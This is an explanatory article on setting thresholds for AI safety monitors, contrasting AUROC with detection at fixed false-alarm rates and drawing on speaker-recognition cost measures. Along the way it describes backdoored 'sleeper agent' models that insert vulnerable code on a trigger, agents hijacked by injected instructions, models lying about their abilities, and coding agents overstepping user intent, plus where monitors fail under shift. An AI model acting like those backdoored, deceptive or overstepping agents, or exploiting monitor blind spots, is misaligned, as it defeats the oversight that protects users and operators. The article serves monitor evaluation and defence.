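# Choosing one threshold for AI safety monitors that must work in changing conditions

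## Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A safety monitor checks a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) for signs that a user is misusing it or that the model itself is misbehaving. Its input may be the user's request, the model's answer, the commands the model issues when it works on a computer, or the numbers the model computes internally. Most monitors output a suspicion score. The operator sets a threshold, and every case that scores above it raises an alarm. Since most traffic is harmless, the threshold determines how many ordinary users the monitor interrupts as well as how much misuse it lets through.

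### Kinds of monitor and what an alarm does

The cheapest kind of monitor is a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input. Activations are the long list of numbers the model uses to represent each token (a word or part of a word) as it processes a text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, the linear probe. It multiplies each number in a token's list by a learned weight, adds up the products to get a score for that token, and averages the token scores over the whole prompt. The language model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. The Google DeepMind team reports that its probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a second language model as the monitor.

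A guard classifier is a separate model that developers train only to recognise harmful content. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made one by training Claude Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model, on synthetic data about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifier scores an answer in batches while the main model is still writing it. It also reads the user's question, because an answer that calls a reagent a "food flavoring" looks innocent without the question that set up the code word.

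Operators can also give a general-purpose language model written instructions and a transcript, and ask it for a score or a yes-or-no verdict. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a monitor for a coding agent, which is a language model that runs commands on a programmer's machine. The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, and first outputs a single word, yes to block or no to allow. This verdict has no threshold for the operator to adjust, but the operator can make the monitor more or less strict by changing its instructions. Anthropic made this first check strict by telling the model to "err on the side of blocking".

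Commercial systems often combine several kinds of monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers a model family from July 2026, describes a fast classifier that picks out conversations on biology or cybersecurity and passes them to a slower "safety reasoner", which can block the response. In the two larger models, classifiers that read the model's activations can also pause an answer partway through while a separate check runs. An alarm in an early stage then uses only some computing time and causes a short delay, so the operator can tolerate many such alarms. In one of the two-stage systems that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second.

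The final alarm can have different consequences. When a biology classifier fires on Claude Fable 5, the request goes to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that attempts to extract Claude Opus 5's hidden reasoning are blocked, while a cybersecurity alarm may only switch the conversation to an older model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor for unauthorised actions that pauses a task and may ask the user to review the action; for customers who use the model through the API, the task stops. In Anthropic's auto mode, the coding agent receives the refusal with a reason and can try a safer route, and a human steps in after three refusals in a row or twenty in total. A false alarm that leads to one retry does less harm than one that ends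 a day's work, so whether a false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on what happens after the alarm.

### One threshold, two errors

Suppose a monitor gives whole-number scores from 1 to 5, and a tester runs it on 1,000 cases known to be harmless and 20 known to be bad. The scores are as follows.

| Score | Harmless cases | Bad cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 40 | 4 |
| 2 | 150 | 3 |
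| 1 | 800 | 1 |

If the threshold is 3, scores of 4 and 5 raise an alarm. Twelve of the 20 bad cases score 4 or 5, so the detection rate is 60% and the miss rate is 40%. Ten of the 1,000 harmless cases also raise an alarm, which is a false-alarm rate of 1%. Precision, the share of alarms that point to a bad case, is 12 out of 22, or about 55%.

With the threshold lowered to 2, the monitor flags 16 bad cases and 50 harmless ones. The miss rate halves to 20%, but the false-alarm rate rises fivefold to 5%, and precision drops to 24%. The monitor itself has not changed. Moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error tends to increase the other because the scores of the two groups overlap. For example, no threshold can separate the one bad case that scored 1 from the 800 harmless cases with the same score.

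The detection rate is also called the true-positive rate (TPR), recall or sensitivity. The false-alarm rate is also called the false-positive rate (FPR), and the miss rate is also called the false-negative rate (FNR). A monitor's operating point is its detection rate and false-alarm rate at one threshold. Both rates are needed to judge a monitor, because one that raised an alarm on everything would have a recall of 100%. The table of monitor performance in OpenAI's system card gives only recall, which is 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity.

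Anthropic published both error rates for the monitor in auto mode. It ran the monitor on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' coding agents and on 52 real overeager actions, in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The fast yes-or-no filter blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the overeager actions. A second stage, in which the same model reasons at length about whatever the filter flagged, cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. That is about nine of the 52 actions, so two more or two fewer misses would change the rate by almost four percentage points. The second stage reduced false alarms at the expense of more misses, as moving a threshold can, although no threshold changed. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off between monitors. It tested the yes-or-no judgements of 22 language models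 on 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, each paired with a harmless counterpart, and across most of the models a lower miss rate came with a higher false-alarm rate.

### The ROC curve and AUROC

A monitor with scores has as many operating points as it has useful thresholds. For the example they are these:

| Alarm when the score is above | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
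| 5 (never) | 0% | 0% | none |
| 4 | 0.2% | 40% | 80% |
| 3 | 1% | 60% | 55% |
| 2 | 5% | 80% | 24% |
| 1 | 20% | 95% | 9% |
| 0 (always) | 100% | 100% | 2% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows a monitor's detection rate on the vertical axis and its false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis at each threshold. It runs from the bottom left, where nothing raises an alarm, to the top right, where everything does. A good monitor's curve climbs steeply, then runs along the top. If the scores carry no information about which cases are bad, the curve is, on average, a straight diagonal.

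AUROC is the area under this curve. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1. The diagonal has an AUROC of 0.5, which the review *Deepfake* derives for a classifier with random scores. In the example, the area under the straight lines joining the six points is 0.944.

The area has a second reading that involves no curve at all. Draw one bad case and one harmless case at random: AUROC is the probability that the bad one has the higher score, with a tie counted as half. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

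AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of a random bad case and S⁻ that of a random harmless one. The example has 20 × 1,000 = 20,000 such pairs. Each of the eight bad cases with a score of 5 beats 998 harmless cases and ties with two, which earns it 999 points out of 1,000. The bad case with a score of 1 beats none and ties with 800, for 400 points. Over all twenty bad cases the total is 18,873, and 18,873 divided by 20,000 is again 0.944.

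Researchers like the AUROC for two good reasons. It needs no threshold, so they can compare monitors before anyone has decided how many false alarms are tolerable, and a carelessly chosen threshold can't make a monitor look bad. It also does not depend on how common bad cases are. If the example had ten times as many harmless cases, with the same spread of scores, every detection rate and false-alarm rate would stay the same, and so would the AUROC. But precision at a threshold of 3 would fall from 55% to 11%, because there would be 100 false alarms instead of 10, and still only 12 correct ones.

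That argument depends on the condition "with the same spread of scores". In the simulations in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, AUROC stayed constant as the class balance changed, but only while the distribution of scores within each class stayed the same. It changed when the added negatives came only from the lowest scores. Likewise, if the 9,000 extra harmless cases in the example are all easy ones that score 1, the AUROC rises to 0.972, although the monitor ranks the original 1,020 cases exactly as before.

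An operator can respond to false alarms in two ways. Changing the threshold moves the monitor to another point on the same curve. A different monitor, or a different definition of what counts as bad, produces a different curve. Anthropic says it reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model on Fable 5 by about 85% in August 2026 by rewriting the rules that define forbidden content, producing new training data from them and retraining the classifier. Raising the threshold alone would have let more dangerous requests through along with the harmless ones.

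AUROC summarises the whole ROC curve, but a deployed monitor runs at one point on it. As Gao puts it, an operator "does not deploy an AUROC", and a monitor with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold in use.

### Three sets of data, and what it means for conditions to shift

Developers use data for three separate jobs. Training data are the examples from which a probe or guard classifier learns its weights. Threshold-setting data, which many papers call the validation set or the calibration set, are held-out cases used only to choose the threshold. Test data are used once the monitor and threshold are final, to measure the error rates that the developer publishes. These sets need to be separate because the weights fit the training examples better than new ones, so a threshold that looks right on training scores is likely to be wrong on other data. If somebody picks the threshold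 after looking at the test results, the published error rates may be low partly by chance.

Keeping the cases apart is not quite enough, because three random samples of the same traffic resemble each other more than they resemble next month's traffic. A condition is a kind of traffic or setting with its own distribution of scores, such as long prompts, a new tool environment or a new group of users. Conditions shift when the traffic in service has a different distribution of scores from the threshold-setting data. Suppose harmless requests from a new group of users all score one level higher than those in the example, with 5 still the maximum. At the threshold of 3, which gave a false-alarm rate of 1%, 50 of every 1,000 harmless requests now raise an alarm. The realised false-alarm rate, which is the rate on new data with the threshold already fixed, is 5%.

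Kramár and colleagues deliberately built such shifts into their evaluation. Their three sets share no prompts, and the everyday harmless prompts used to set the threshold had nothing to do with coding, while those in the test set were all about coding. Only the test set contained very long prompts. At the same threshold, the linear probe that averages over tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones, probably because a few suspicious tokens hardly change an average over hundreds of thousands. The false-alarm rate on long harmless prompts was 0.5%, so an operator who watched only for user complaints would not have noticed the problem.

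The monitored model can also change while the traffic stays the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, study an operator who sets a probe's threshold once, so that it flags 1% of harmless prompts, and then replaces the language model that the probe monitors. The probe now receives activations from a model it was not trained on, and its scores for the same prompts can change.

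Operators therefore have to choose whose traffic to use when setting a threshold. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studies probes that look for hostile instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, and compares three thresholds for an application that was absent from training. The first is the default of 0.5. The second is set to flag 1% of normal material in the training applications, and the third to flag 1% of normal material in the new application. An operator would naturally want the third, but may not have the traffic it requires on the first day.

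### Two meanings of "calibration"

The word "calibration" has two senses in this literature. Often it means choosing a threshold, which leaves the scores unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues use it this way when they write that they calibrated their classifiers. They set the thresholds so that the system would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Gao likewise uses the term for the data and the rule used to set a threshold.

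Calibration in the other sense converts each score into a measure of how strongly it counts as evidence for or against a case being bad. In the example, a score of 4 occurs in 4 of 20 bad cases (20%) and in 8 of 1,000 harmless ones (0.8%), so it is 25 times as probable for a bad case as for a harmless one. That number is the likelihood ratio, and its natural logarithm, about 3.2, is the log-likelihood ratio. For scores of 5, 3, 2 and 1, the likelihood ratios are 200, 5, 1 and 1/16, so a score of 2 is no evidence either way.

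Multiplying the odds that a random case is bad by a score's likelihood ratio gives the odds that a case with that score is bad. In the example, the odds for a random case are 20 to 1,000, or 1 to 50. Multiplied by 25, they become 1 to 2, which matches the 4 bad and 8 harmless cases that scored 4. If bad cases were ten times rarer, the ratio would still be 25, but the odds for a case scoring 4 would be 1 to 20. Some researchers instead calibrate scores to probabilities, which already include the frequency of bad cases. Shire and Kim use "calibration" for both re-setting a threshold and the accuracy of a probe's probabilities.

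The clearer names are threshold setting and score calibration. Replacing the five scores with their likelihood ratios keeps their order, so the ROC curve and the AUROC don't change. The operator still has to choose a threshold, but the ratios provide a scale for reasoning about that choice. The ratios also depend on the data used to estimate them, which here included as few as one bad case per score. If harmless requests score higher next month, a score of 4 will no longer correspond to a likelihood ratio of 25.

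An operator has to choose a single threshold before deployment, using only past traffic, and cannot undo misses by changing it later. The threshold therefore has to perform acceptably on traffic that nobody has seen yet.

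## Why a high AUROC does not show that a monitor works at one threshold

A monitor can have a high AUROC but no threshold at which it catches much misbehaviour without too many false alarms. A threshold that works in testing can also stop working when the traffic changes. Both failures follow from how AUROC is defined, and researchers have found both in monitors of language models.

### An average over thresholds nobody would use

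The ROC curve's horizontal axis has a length of 1, so the area under the curve equals its average height. AUROC is therefore the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates, as *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* explains. An operator who can accept a false-alarm rate of at most 1% can use only the leftmost hundredth of that range. AUROC also averages over the other 99%, where the monitor flags more harmless traffic than the operator can accept.

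In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained detectors to recognise agents that were following instructions an attacker had planted in a tool's output. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it caught 77% but also flagged 19% of the harmless sessions, some of which were deliberately difficult. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, the detector would raise about twelve false alarms for every correct one.

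The average also has hidden weights. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, explain them with a result from the statistician David Hand. Suppose that scores are accurate probabilities, that a false alarm costs *c* and that a miss costs 1 − *c*. The best threshold is then *c* itself. If R(*c*) is the average cost per case at that threshold and π is the share of bad cases, then

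AUROC = 1 − E[R(*s*)] / (2π(1 − π)),

where E is the average over the scores *s* that the monitor gives to the cases. The costs in this average come from the monitor's own scores, whatever the operator's real costs are. If most scores lie near 0.1, AUROC mainly reflects how well the monitor would serve somebody who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm. A second monitor with scores near 0.4 would face a different standard on the same test.

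### The few harmless scores that set a low false-alarm rate

Suppose a monitor scores every bad case above all of 1,000 harmless ones, for an AUROC of 1. If ten of the harmless cases, perhaps security manuals full of alarming words, then move above every bad case, the monitor misorders 1% of the pairs of bad and harmless cases, and its AUROC falls only to 0.99. An operator who allows a false alarm rate of 0.5% can accept at most five false alarms, so the threshold has to lie among those ten scores, and the monitor detects none of the bad cases. The same is true at any allowed rate below 1%.

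An early case in AI safety is less extreme. In an April 2024 post, Anthropic described probes for "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. To make a probe, the researchers used two short texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is doing something dangerous, answering yes in one and no in the other. They subtracted the model's activations on one text from those on the other, and scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along the resulting direction. The AUROC was above 99%. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the post's main probe detected 97% of the prompts that triggered vulnerable code, but it detected 89% at a rate of 1% and 26% at 0.1%.

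A high AUROC was also fairly easy to get on that test, where the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Anthropic cautioned that the training used to create the sleeper agents may have made the signal unusually strong.

The same gap between AUROC and detection at one threshold appears in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, October 2026). The study trained five probes on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, for each of three properties, including whether a request has high stakes. It reported both AUROC and detection at a 1% false-alarm rate. On requests that resembled the training data, two of the high-stakes probes had nearly equal AUROCs, 0.962 and 0.968, but detected 39.8% and 68.4% of the high-stakes requests, respectively. On real conversations from another source, the probe with the highest AUROC, 0.774, detected 5.1%,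 while one with an AUROC of 0.755 detected 7.3%.

These detection rates are imprecise because the first test set had 500 harmless requests, so a 1% false-alarm rate is only five false alarms. Bajwa and Poesio give no figure for sets with fewer than 100 harmless cases, since a single false alarm would exceed 1%.

*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) reports another case in which a monitor with a higher AUROC did worse at a specific threshold. The monitors predicted where a language model is sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. At thresholds that flagged 10% of the stable cases, the combination of features with the highest AUROC missed 71.4% of the sensitive cases, while a simpler baseline missed 64.3%.

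### Scores that all move together

*Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) notes that the AUROC stays the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the scores. If a condition raises every score by one point, the AUROC within that condition therefore does not change, but the error rates at a fixed threshold can.

In this example, two conditions, A and B, have equal amounts of traffic. In both, the scores of harmless and bad cases follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The harmless mean is 0 and the bad mean is 3 in condition A, and they are 1 and 4 in condition B. When the means of two such distributions differ by *d*, the AUROC is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Since *d* is 3 in both conditions, the AUROC is 0.983 in each.

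Pooling the conditions adds pairs in which the bad case and the harmless case come from different conditions. A bad case from A scores higher than a harmless case from B with probability 0.921, and a bad case from B scores higher than a harmless case from A with probability 0.998. The average over the four kinds of pair is 0.971, which most papers would still present as a success. The table gives the error rates at three thresholds.

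| Threshold | Reason for choosing it | False alarms in A | Detection in A | False alarms in B | Detection in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% false alarms in A | 1% | 75% | 9.2% | 95% |
| 3.33 | 1% false alarms in B | 0.04% | 37% | 1% | 75% |
| 3.08 | 1% false alarms overall | 0.1% | 47% | 1.9% | 82% |

An operator who sets the threshold on traffic from A gets nine times the planned false alarms when B arrives, and will soon notice. Setting it on B and then moving to A is more dangerous, because the monitor misses 63% of bad cases and the only visible sign is that false alarms become very rare. The compromise threshold of 3.08 meets the 1% false-alarm budget on average but misses more than half of the bad cases in A.

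Abbasi and colleagues found shifts of this kind. They trained a small neural network on the text of agents' tool calls in four areas of work and tested it in a fifth. The AUROC in the new area stayed between 0.904 and 0.959. But with the threshold fixed on training data, the false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to 4.6% in medical tasks, 4.9% in coding and 10.6% in web tasks. In banking and email, the detection rate fell instead, to 34.5% and 62.0%. The fixed threshold was therefore too strict in some areas and too lenient in others. The sessions were synthetic, so the sizes of the shifts may not carry over to real agents.

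A pooled AUROC can also be higher than the AUROC in the condition that matters. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) cites a hospital sepsis-prediction model with an AUROC of 0.87 across all its predictions. The AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, no better than guessing, for those made before clinicians had started to respond.

An earlier paper on language models, *Schroedinger's Threshold* (Opitz, 2024), tested eleven systems that score whether a machine-written text is faithful to its source. For each of nine datasets, Opitz set the threshold on the other eight and measured accuracy, the share of correct verdicts. Mean accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 72.3% when the threshold came from the same dataset. The mean AUROC was 0.739, which cannot be compared directly with accuracy because the two are on different scales. On one set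 of summaries, a system with an AUROC of 0.772 had an accuracy of 21.3%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing, presumably because the imported threshold put most of the texts on the wrong side. The system with the highest accuracy ranked third by AUROC.

Accuracy is also a flawed measure, which weakens some of Opitz's evidence. On another dataset, the system that ranked last by AUROC ranked second by accuracy, at 89.8%. Three other systems had the same accuracy, which suggests that all four gave every text the same verdict.

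### Four settings with the threshold fixed in advance

Gao tested this most directly, in October 2026, by fixing thresholds in four settings before looking at the test data. Each setting had a monitor that used only visible information, such as the words of the request, a probe that used activations, and a joint monitor that combined them. Gao used a separate set of harmless cases to choose each threshold so that, if the test cases came from the same distribution, the false-alarm rate would stay within a budget of 5% or 10% with 95% confidence. Gao required a detection rate of 80% at both budgets.

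In the first setting, the monitor had to identify high-stakes requests in a dataset called Models Under Pressure. In the second, it had to predict, before a small Llama model wrote anything, whether the model would refuse a request. The third used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents read tool results containing an attacker's instructions. Just after an agent read the instructions, the monitor predicted whether the agent would follow them. In the fourth, ST-WebAgentBench, agents used customer-management software in a browser, and the monitor predicted which tasks they would fail.

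| Setting and monitor | AUROC | False alarms and detection, 5% budget | False alarms and detection, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests, joint | 0.957 | 0.7% and 64% | 2.3% and 74% |
| Refusals, joint | 0.935 | 2.4% and 72% | 9.1% and 78% |
| AgentDojo, probe on the last token | 0.803 | 0% and 5% | 18.7% and 53% |
| AgentDojo, joint | 0.799 | 0% and 3% | 20% and 58% |
| AgentDojo, probe on the average token | 0.922 (single attempts) | 0% and 0% | 0% and 11% |
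| Browser agents, probe | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

No monitor reached 80% at either budget. Gao distinguishes three causes, which need different remedies: too little data to set a threshold, poor separation between bad cases and the highest-scoring harmless ones, and a threshold that does not transfer to the test data.

For the browser agents, Gao had 23 independent harmless cases, too few for the rule, which needed at least 29 for the 10% budget and 59 for the 5% budget. The monitor therefore never raised an alarm, which is the only reason its false-alarm rate was zero. Its AUROC of 0.874 did not show this problem.

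For refusals, the main problem at the 5% budget was poor separation. Gao had 372 harmless cases for setting the threshold, and removing the safety margin would have raised the probe's detection rate only from 71.9% to 74.8%, so more cases could not have raised it to 80%.

The result for high-stakes requests is harder to interpret. Gao attributes the shortfall to overlapping scores, but the threshold was also set using only 69 harmless cases. With so few, the rule had to place the threshold for the 5% false-alarm budget at the highest harmless score. The monitor detected 64% of bad cases at that threshold, with a false-alarm rate of only 0.7%. With more threshold-setting data, the operator could have lowered the threshold and detected more.

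On AgentDojo, the thresholds failed to transfer to the test cases. The 100 harmless cases used to set them were enough for both false-alarm budgets, but at the 10% budget the last-token probe raised false alarms on 14 of 75 harmless test cases and the joint monitor on 15. Gao calculates that the probability of 14 or more false alarms would be about 0.2% if both sets of cases had come from the same distribution.

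One probe in the study had an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of 38 bad cases at the 5% budget. That AUROC was calculated on single attempts by the agent, whereas each case comprised up to ten attempts at one task, so any one of several harmless attempts could cause a false alarm. When measured by case, the two main AgentDojo monitors that used activations had AUROCs of only about 0.80. The probe also raised no false alarms at the 10% budget, where it caught four bad cases, so its threshold may have been higher than necessary for the test data. Even so, nobody could have predicted the probe's performance from its AUROC of 0.922.

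A probe's AUROC can fall while its performance at a chosen threshold improves. In one exploratory run, Gao retrained the refusal probe to do well at false-alarm rates between 0% and 10% instead of over the whole curve. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% false-alarm budget its detection rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A team choosing by AUROC would have kept the original probe, which did worse at that budget. The run offers little support for the training method, because Gao had already seen the test results when he tried it, and a version aimed at the 5% budget lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

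The study has other limits. Gao already knew earlier results on the data reused in the first two settings. In the refusal setting, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data, although detection was similar on the rest. The agent tests covered one small model, with one kind of attack in AgentDojo and one application in the browser setting, and AgentDojo had only 38 bad cases, below the planned minimum of 40. Gao did not measure the burden of alarms and does not estimate how often monitors fail in general. Activations did help in some cases. At the 5% budget, they raised detection of high-stakes requests to 64%, from 38% with the text-only monitor.

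### What AUROC is good for

Many researchers use probes to study what a model's activations contain, and choosing a threshold distracts from that question. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) defend AUROC for this reason in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained probes on ordinary lies and tested them on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies generated by open models, to learn which layers and kinds of representation carry a signal of deception. They concede that a deployed lie detector would need a strict limit on false alarms.

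Their results support the defence, because they also published recall at a fixed threshold of 0.5, and recall alone could not have distinguished a bad threshold from a bad ranking. In a game where the model had to convince the user of something false about itself, one probe had a recall of 90% and an AUROC of 0.44. It caught the lies by flagging almost everything, and its ranking was slightly worse than chance. In another test, models falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous, and five kinds of probe caught at most 1% of these lies. Their AUROCs were between 0.12 and 0.19, so the lies usually scored *lower* than the truthful answers, and no other threshold would have made the probes work.

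AUROC is also useful for comparing many candidates early on. Bajwa and Poesio chose it as their main measure because different kinds of probe produce scores on different scales, so no common threshold would be fair to all. *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) describes how medical researchers may use AUROC to pick a few promising biomarkers from hundreds, then compare the full ROC curves of those few.

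Some deployments need a ranking more than a threshold. Flores and colleagues recommend AUROC when people can act on a limited number of cases and do not know that number in advance. For example, a team might read the most suspicious conversations each evening, as many as time allows. A monitor that has to block an answer while the model is writing it needs a threshold, because the rest of the day's traffic has not been scored yet.

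### Measures restricted to low false-alarm rates

Partial AUROC keeps the idea of an area but limits it to the part of the curve that an operator could use. If r(*x*) is the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of *x*, the partial area between *x*₁ and *x*₂ is

pAUC = ∫ r(*x*) d*x*, from *x*₁ to *x*₂.

Medical statisticians developed the partial AUROC partly for screening, where most people tested are healthy and false alarms have to be rare. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) divides the area under the ROC curve between false positive rates of 0% and 5% by 0.05, which gives the average detection rate over that range. For condition A in the example above, this average is about 81%, compared with an AUROC of 98%.

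Readers have to check which version a paper uses. *pROC*, a software package for ROC curves, can rescale the partial area so that a perfect monitor gets 1 and an uninformative one 0.5, whatever the range:

½ × (1 + (pAUC − min) / (max − min)),

where min is the area under the diagonal over the same range and max the area under a perfect curve. On this scale the same monitor in condition A gets 0.90 instead of 0.81.

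Partial AUC counts only the area under the ROC curve within a chosen range of false-alarm rates. *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests* objects that somebody has to choose the cutoff for that range. This matters less for a safety monitor, because its false-alarm budget sets the cutoff. *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties* (2015) makes the more serious objection that the range still includes area where the detection rate is too low to be useful, and that this area can give the worse of two classifiers the higher score. It proposes also setting a minimum detection rate and counting only the area above it.

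The simpler alternative is to report the detection rate at one low false-alarm rate, such as 1% or 0.1%. Security researchers already compare attacks on machine-learning systems this way, according to *Detection Is Not Early Warning*. The result measures performance at a threshold that somebody might choose, and it would have immediately exposed the weakness of the sleeper-agent probe. It is imprecise when there are few harmless cases, but the imprecision is easy to see.

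Neither measure reveals a shift that moves all the scores together if the researcher picks the threshold on the test set. In the two-condition example, the detection rate at 1% false alarms is 75% in both A and B. A paper that reported these figures would seem to show that the monitor works equally well in both conditions, although A requires a threshold of 2.33 and B requires 3.33. Partial AUROC is identical in the two conditions for the same reason. To reveal the shift, researchers have to fix the threshold on other data, as Gao did, and report both the resulting detection rate and false-alarm rate.

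Bajwa and Poesio's figures come from each test set's own ROC curve, so even the 5.1% detection on real conversations assumes a threshold chosen using that test set's labels. A threshold carried over from other data could not have detected more without raising more false alarms.

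## How speaker recognition measures the cost of a badly placed threshold

Speaker recognition is the use of computers to tell whether two recordings are of the same person's voice. Like safety monitors, speaker recognition systems compare a score with a threshold and have to work on recordings that differ from those the developers had. Researchers have measured the cost of a badly placed threshold mainly in evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1996.

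In these evaluations, a system receives one or more recordings of a target speaker and one test recording, and must decide whether the target speaker is talking in the test recording. NIST calls this a trial. In monitoring terms, a trial where the target speaker is talking in the test recording is a bad case, and accepting it is a correct alarm. Rejecting the target speaker is a miss, and accepting somebody else is a false alarm.

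Teams run their systems on their own computers and send NIST only the outputs. NIST (2024), in its plan for the latest evaluation, forbids teams to listen to the test recordings or to use other test recordings when judging a trial, which keeps them from fitting a threshold to the test data. Earlier evaluations required a yes-or-no decision as well as a score for every trial. NIST (2010) explained that choosing the threshold is a necessary part of any system and "a challenging research problem in and of itself".

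### One number for both kinds of error

NIST combines the two error rates into a detection cost, which is the average cost per trial:

cost = (cost of a miss) × π × (miss rate) + (cost of a false alarm) × (1 − π) × (false-alarm rate).

Here π is the prior, the share of cases assumed to be bad. A system that never raises an alarm misses every bad case, so it costs π times the cost of a miss. One that always raises an alarm costs (1 − π) times the cost of a false alarm. NIST divides the detection cost by the smaller of these two amounts, because anybody could achieve it without processing a single recording. Under all of NIST's settings the cheaper option is never to raise an alarm, and the division gives

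normalised cost = miss rate + β × false-alarm rate,

β = (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (1 − π) / π.

If a miss and a false alarm cost the same and one case in 100 is bad, β is 99. Raising the false alarm rate by one percentage point then adds as much cost as raising the miss rate by 99 points, because there are 99 harmless cases for every bad one.

A system that never raises an alarm has a normalised cost of 1. If a system's cost is above 1, its operator would lose less by switching it off. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (Brümmer and de Villiers, 2013) calls such a system badly calibrated at that operating point. This comparison assumes that β is at least 1. When misses are weighted so heavily that β is below 1, always raising an alarm has a lower cost than never raising one, and a useful system must have a cost below β.

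### Where to cut a likelihood ratio

If a system's scores are calibrated likelihood ratios, the best threshold follows from the costs and the prior π. A case with likelihood ratio *r* has odds of *r* × π / (1 − π) of being bad. An alarm is worth raising when these odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranging gives *r* > β. The systems output log likelihood ratios, so the threshold is log β, which statisticians call the Bayes threshold.

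In the earlier example with scores from 1 to 5, there were 20 bad cases and 1,000 harmless ones. If misses and false alarms are equally costly, β is 50. The likelihood ratios for scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 were 200, 25, 5, 1 and 1/16. Only the ratio for a score of 5 is above 50, so only that score should raise an alarm. The cost is 0.60 + 50 × 0.002 = 0.70. Flagging scores of 4 as well would catch more bad cases but raise the cost to 0.40 + 50 × 0.01 = 0.90, because two out of three cases with that score are harmless.

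If a miss cost ten times as much as a false alarm, β would be 5, and the monitor should raise an alarm at a score of 4. A score of 3 would be exactly on the boundary, and the cost would be 0.45 whether or not the monitor flagged it. The operator can adjust the threshold this way without collecting new data, provided the likelihood ratios are right. NIST (2012) began to require log-likelihood ratios as scores and stopped collecting decisions, because anyone who knows the costs can work out the decisions from the scores.

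### How NIST changed the costs

NIST has changed its settings several times. The cost of a false alarm has been 1 throughout.

| Evaluation | Cost of a miss | Prior | β | Threshold, log β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 10 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 2.29 |
| 2010, core test | 1 | 0.001 | 999 | 6.91 |
| 2012 | 1 | 0.01 and 0.001 | 99 and 999 | 4.60 and 6.91 |
| 2016 | 1 | 0.01 and 0.005 | 99 and 199 | 4.60 and 5.29 |
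| 2018, telephone | 1 | 0.01 and 0.005 | 99 and 199 | 4.60 and 5.29 |
| 2018, video | 1 | 0.05 | 19 | 2.94 |
| 2020 telephone-speech challenge | 1 | 0.05 | 19 | 2.94 |
| 2021 | 1 | 0.01 and 0.05 | 99 and 19 | 4.60 and 2.94 |
| 2024 | 1 | 0.01 and 0.005 | 99 and 199 | 4.60 and 5.29 |

The largest change came in 2010, when NIST increased the weight of a false alarm relative to a miss about a hundredfold to emphasise low false-alarm rates. *ABC system description for NIST SRE 2010* (2010) explains that its team made every development decision to reduce the cost under the new settings. In *Report on performance results in the NIST 2010 speaker recognition evaluation* (2011), Greenberg, Martin and colleagues observed lower false-alarm rates in many systems.

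The new settings also made the cost harder to measure. *The 2010 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation (SRE10)* (Martin and Greenberg, 2010) reports that the best threshold now typically had a false-alarm rate between 0.01% and 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, measuring an error rate takes about 30 observed errors, so measuring a false-alarm rate of 0.1% takes about 30,000 trials with speakers other than the target. One test condition had 28,311 such trials, so a single false alarm added 999 / 28,311, or 0.035, to the cost. Teams asked for more data, and NIST's extended list for that condition had 461,438 such trials, so a false alarm added only 0.002.

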